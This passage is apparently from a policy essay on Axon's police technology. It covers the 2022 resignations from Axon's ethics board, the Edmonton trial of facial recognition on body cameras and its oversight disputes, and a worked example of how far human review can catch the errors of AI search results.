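In 2022, members of the board, including Barry Friedman, who had chaired it, resigned over Axon's plans for a drone carrying a Taser. The Associated Press counts eight resignations and Malwarebytes nine. The resignations drew public attention to the dispute but also removed some of the people most willing to object from inside the company.

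Axon says its current Ethics and Equity Advisory Council is independent and guides the "ethical, inclusive, and accountable design" of its products. Axon's October 2026 announcement of the Body 5 camera doesn't mention any power for the council to delay or block a release, or any duty to publish the council's advice. Axon may often follow that advice, but outsiders can't tell when it doesn't.

Police departments could give such a council more influence by signing contracts that require Axon to hand over the council's written review of every new feature, along with any objections the company rejected. Axon could reply that members would speak less frankly if customers read their advice. A signed summary of the council's main concerns would address most of that objection.

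### The Edmonton trial

In December 2025, Axon returned to face matching, a technology it had set aside. Up to 50 Edmonton police officers began a trial of Axon cameras that compared people's faces with police watchlists. The same cameras and approval process could later allow live searches by clothing or build.

The flags and cautions watchlist held 6,341 people whom police had flagged as violent, armed, likely to escape or otherwise high-risk. Another watchlist held 724 people with at least one warrant for a serious crime. Ann-Li Cooke, Axon's director of responsible AI, said the company wanted the trial to target people "with serious offenses", but roughly nine in ten entries came from the flags and cautions list, which can include people without an outstanding warrant.

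The system ran in "Silent Mode", so officers received no alerts on the street. Specially trained staff were to check possible matches later, the Western Standard reported. This was a sensible way to test the software without letting its errors cause a wrongful stop, but it could not show how officers would react to a live alert.

Kurt Martin, the acting superintendent in charge, said in a release published by the Municipal Information Network (2025) that the technology was meant to improve officers' awareness and keep officers and the public safe. He also told Global News that it might shorten investigations by identifying wanted suspects. Investigators can use stored video, so only the safety argument requires live alerts. Malwarebytes reports that the camera captured faces within about four feet, which would give an officer very little warning of a dangerous person.

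Friedman criticised Axon for going ahead with the pilot without enough public debate, testing or outside review. He said it lacked transparency and accountability, though he did not object to pilots in general. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and said the decision did not belong to police alone, "and certainly not" to vendors.

Smith replied that the trial was "early-stage field research", not a product launch, and that testing outside the United States would help Axon develop safeguards. He said the technology had become significantly more accurate since 2019. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people, and said a person must review every match.

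Neither answer fully addresses Friedman's objection. Describing the trial as research doesn't explain why the people on camera had no say in it, and the claim of better accuracy is hard to judge without the test results. Axon also declined to name the company that supplied the face-matching software, though Biometric Update later reported that it was Corsight.

Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on 2 December, the day they announced the trial. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that she thought they needed her approval first. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need approval at the trial stage. The Edmonton Police Commission, the force's civilian oversight body, had reviewed the plan in September and did not object because it was only a test.

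Before Edmonton police tested facial recognition on body cameras, Canada's privacy commissioners had warned in *Privacy guidance on facial recognition for police agencies* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada) that the law on police use of the technology was insufficient. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argues that the Edmonton trial had no legal basis. Ben Henderson, chair of the Edmonton Police Commission, disputes this. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Robertson calls the trial probably the highest-risk police algorithm programme she has seen in Canada.

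The trial produced less data than planned. Police ran it only in daylight, which lasts less than eight hours in Edmonton in December, and a "critical fault" stopped face matching for a week. They asked for three more weeks in January, but Biometric Update could not find out whether they got them.

In spring 2026, Henderson said he expected the police to issue a report before taking further action. They do not appear to have published one since, and R Street's November 2026 account of the trial gives no results. So there are still no public figures on how many matches were right, how many listed people the software missed, or whether it made more mistakes about darker-skinned people.

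### What a reviewer can catch

Axon, R Street and the Edmonton police all rely on human review. A reviewer can remove many false positives, but usually sees only what the software selected. In the earlier search for a dark hoodie, jeans and a backpack, the software returned 244 of 10,000 people. Suppose a reviewer checks all 244, rejects 90% of those who don't fit the description and keeps 95% of those who do.

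| | Software alone | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| People who fit the description | 146 | 139 |
| People who don't fit | 98 | 10 |
| Share of results that fit | 60% | 93% |
| Chance that one result is the suspect | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the suspect is among the results | 73% | 69% |

Human review makes the labels much better, but each person still labeled afterward is almost certainly innocent. A department could truthfully say that a reviewer had confirmed every match, which might lead an officer to think the evidence is far stronger than it is.

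The reviewer also never sees the 54 people the software missed. Looking at a few rejected stills won't reveal much, because those 54 are spread among 9,756 people, and a random sample of 100 would more likely than not include none of them. The Edmonton design has the same problem. Staff who check only possible matches can count the false ones, but they won't find a wanted person the software missed. If officers come to rely on live alerts, such a miss could make them less careful with someone dangerous.

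Departments can measure how often the software misses people by having volunteers walk past officers' cameras, either in agreed clothes or after adding their photographs to a test watchlist. They could also test the reviewers by mixing in stills that the software scored low, without showing the scores. If reviewers approve many wrong matches, they are probably trusting the software instead of checking it.

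Careful review uses up some of the time that the software saves. R Street reports that in a 2024 randomised trial at the University of South Carolina, AI report-writing software did not make police more efficient, because officers spent the time they saved checking its drafts. Attribute search saves more time, and a department could use some of it to have a second reviewer look for evidence that each remaining person is innocent. This reviewer would know the facts of the case but not the software's ranking.
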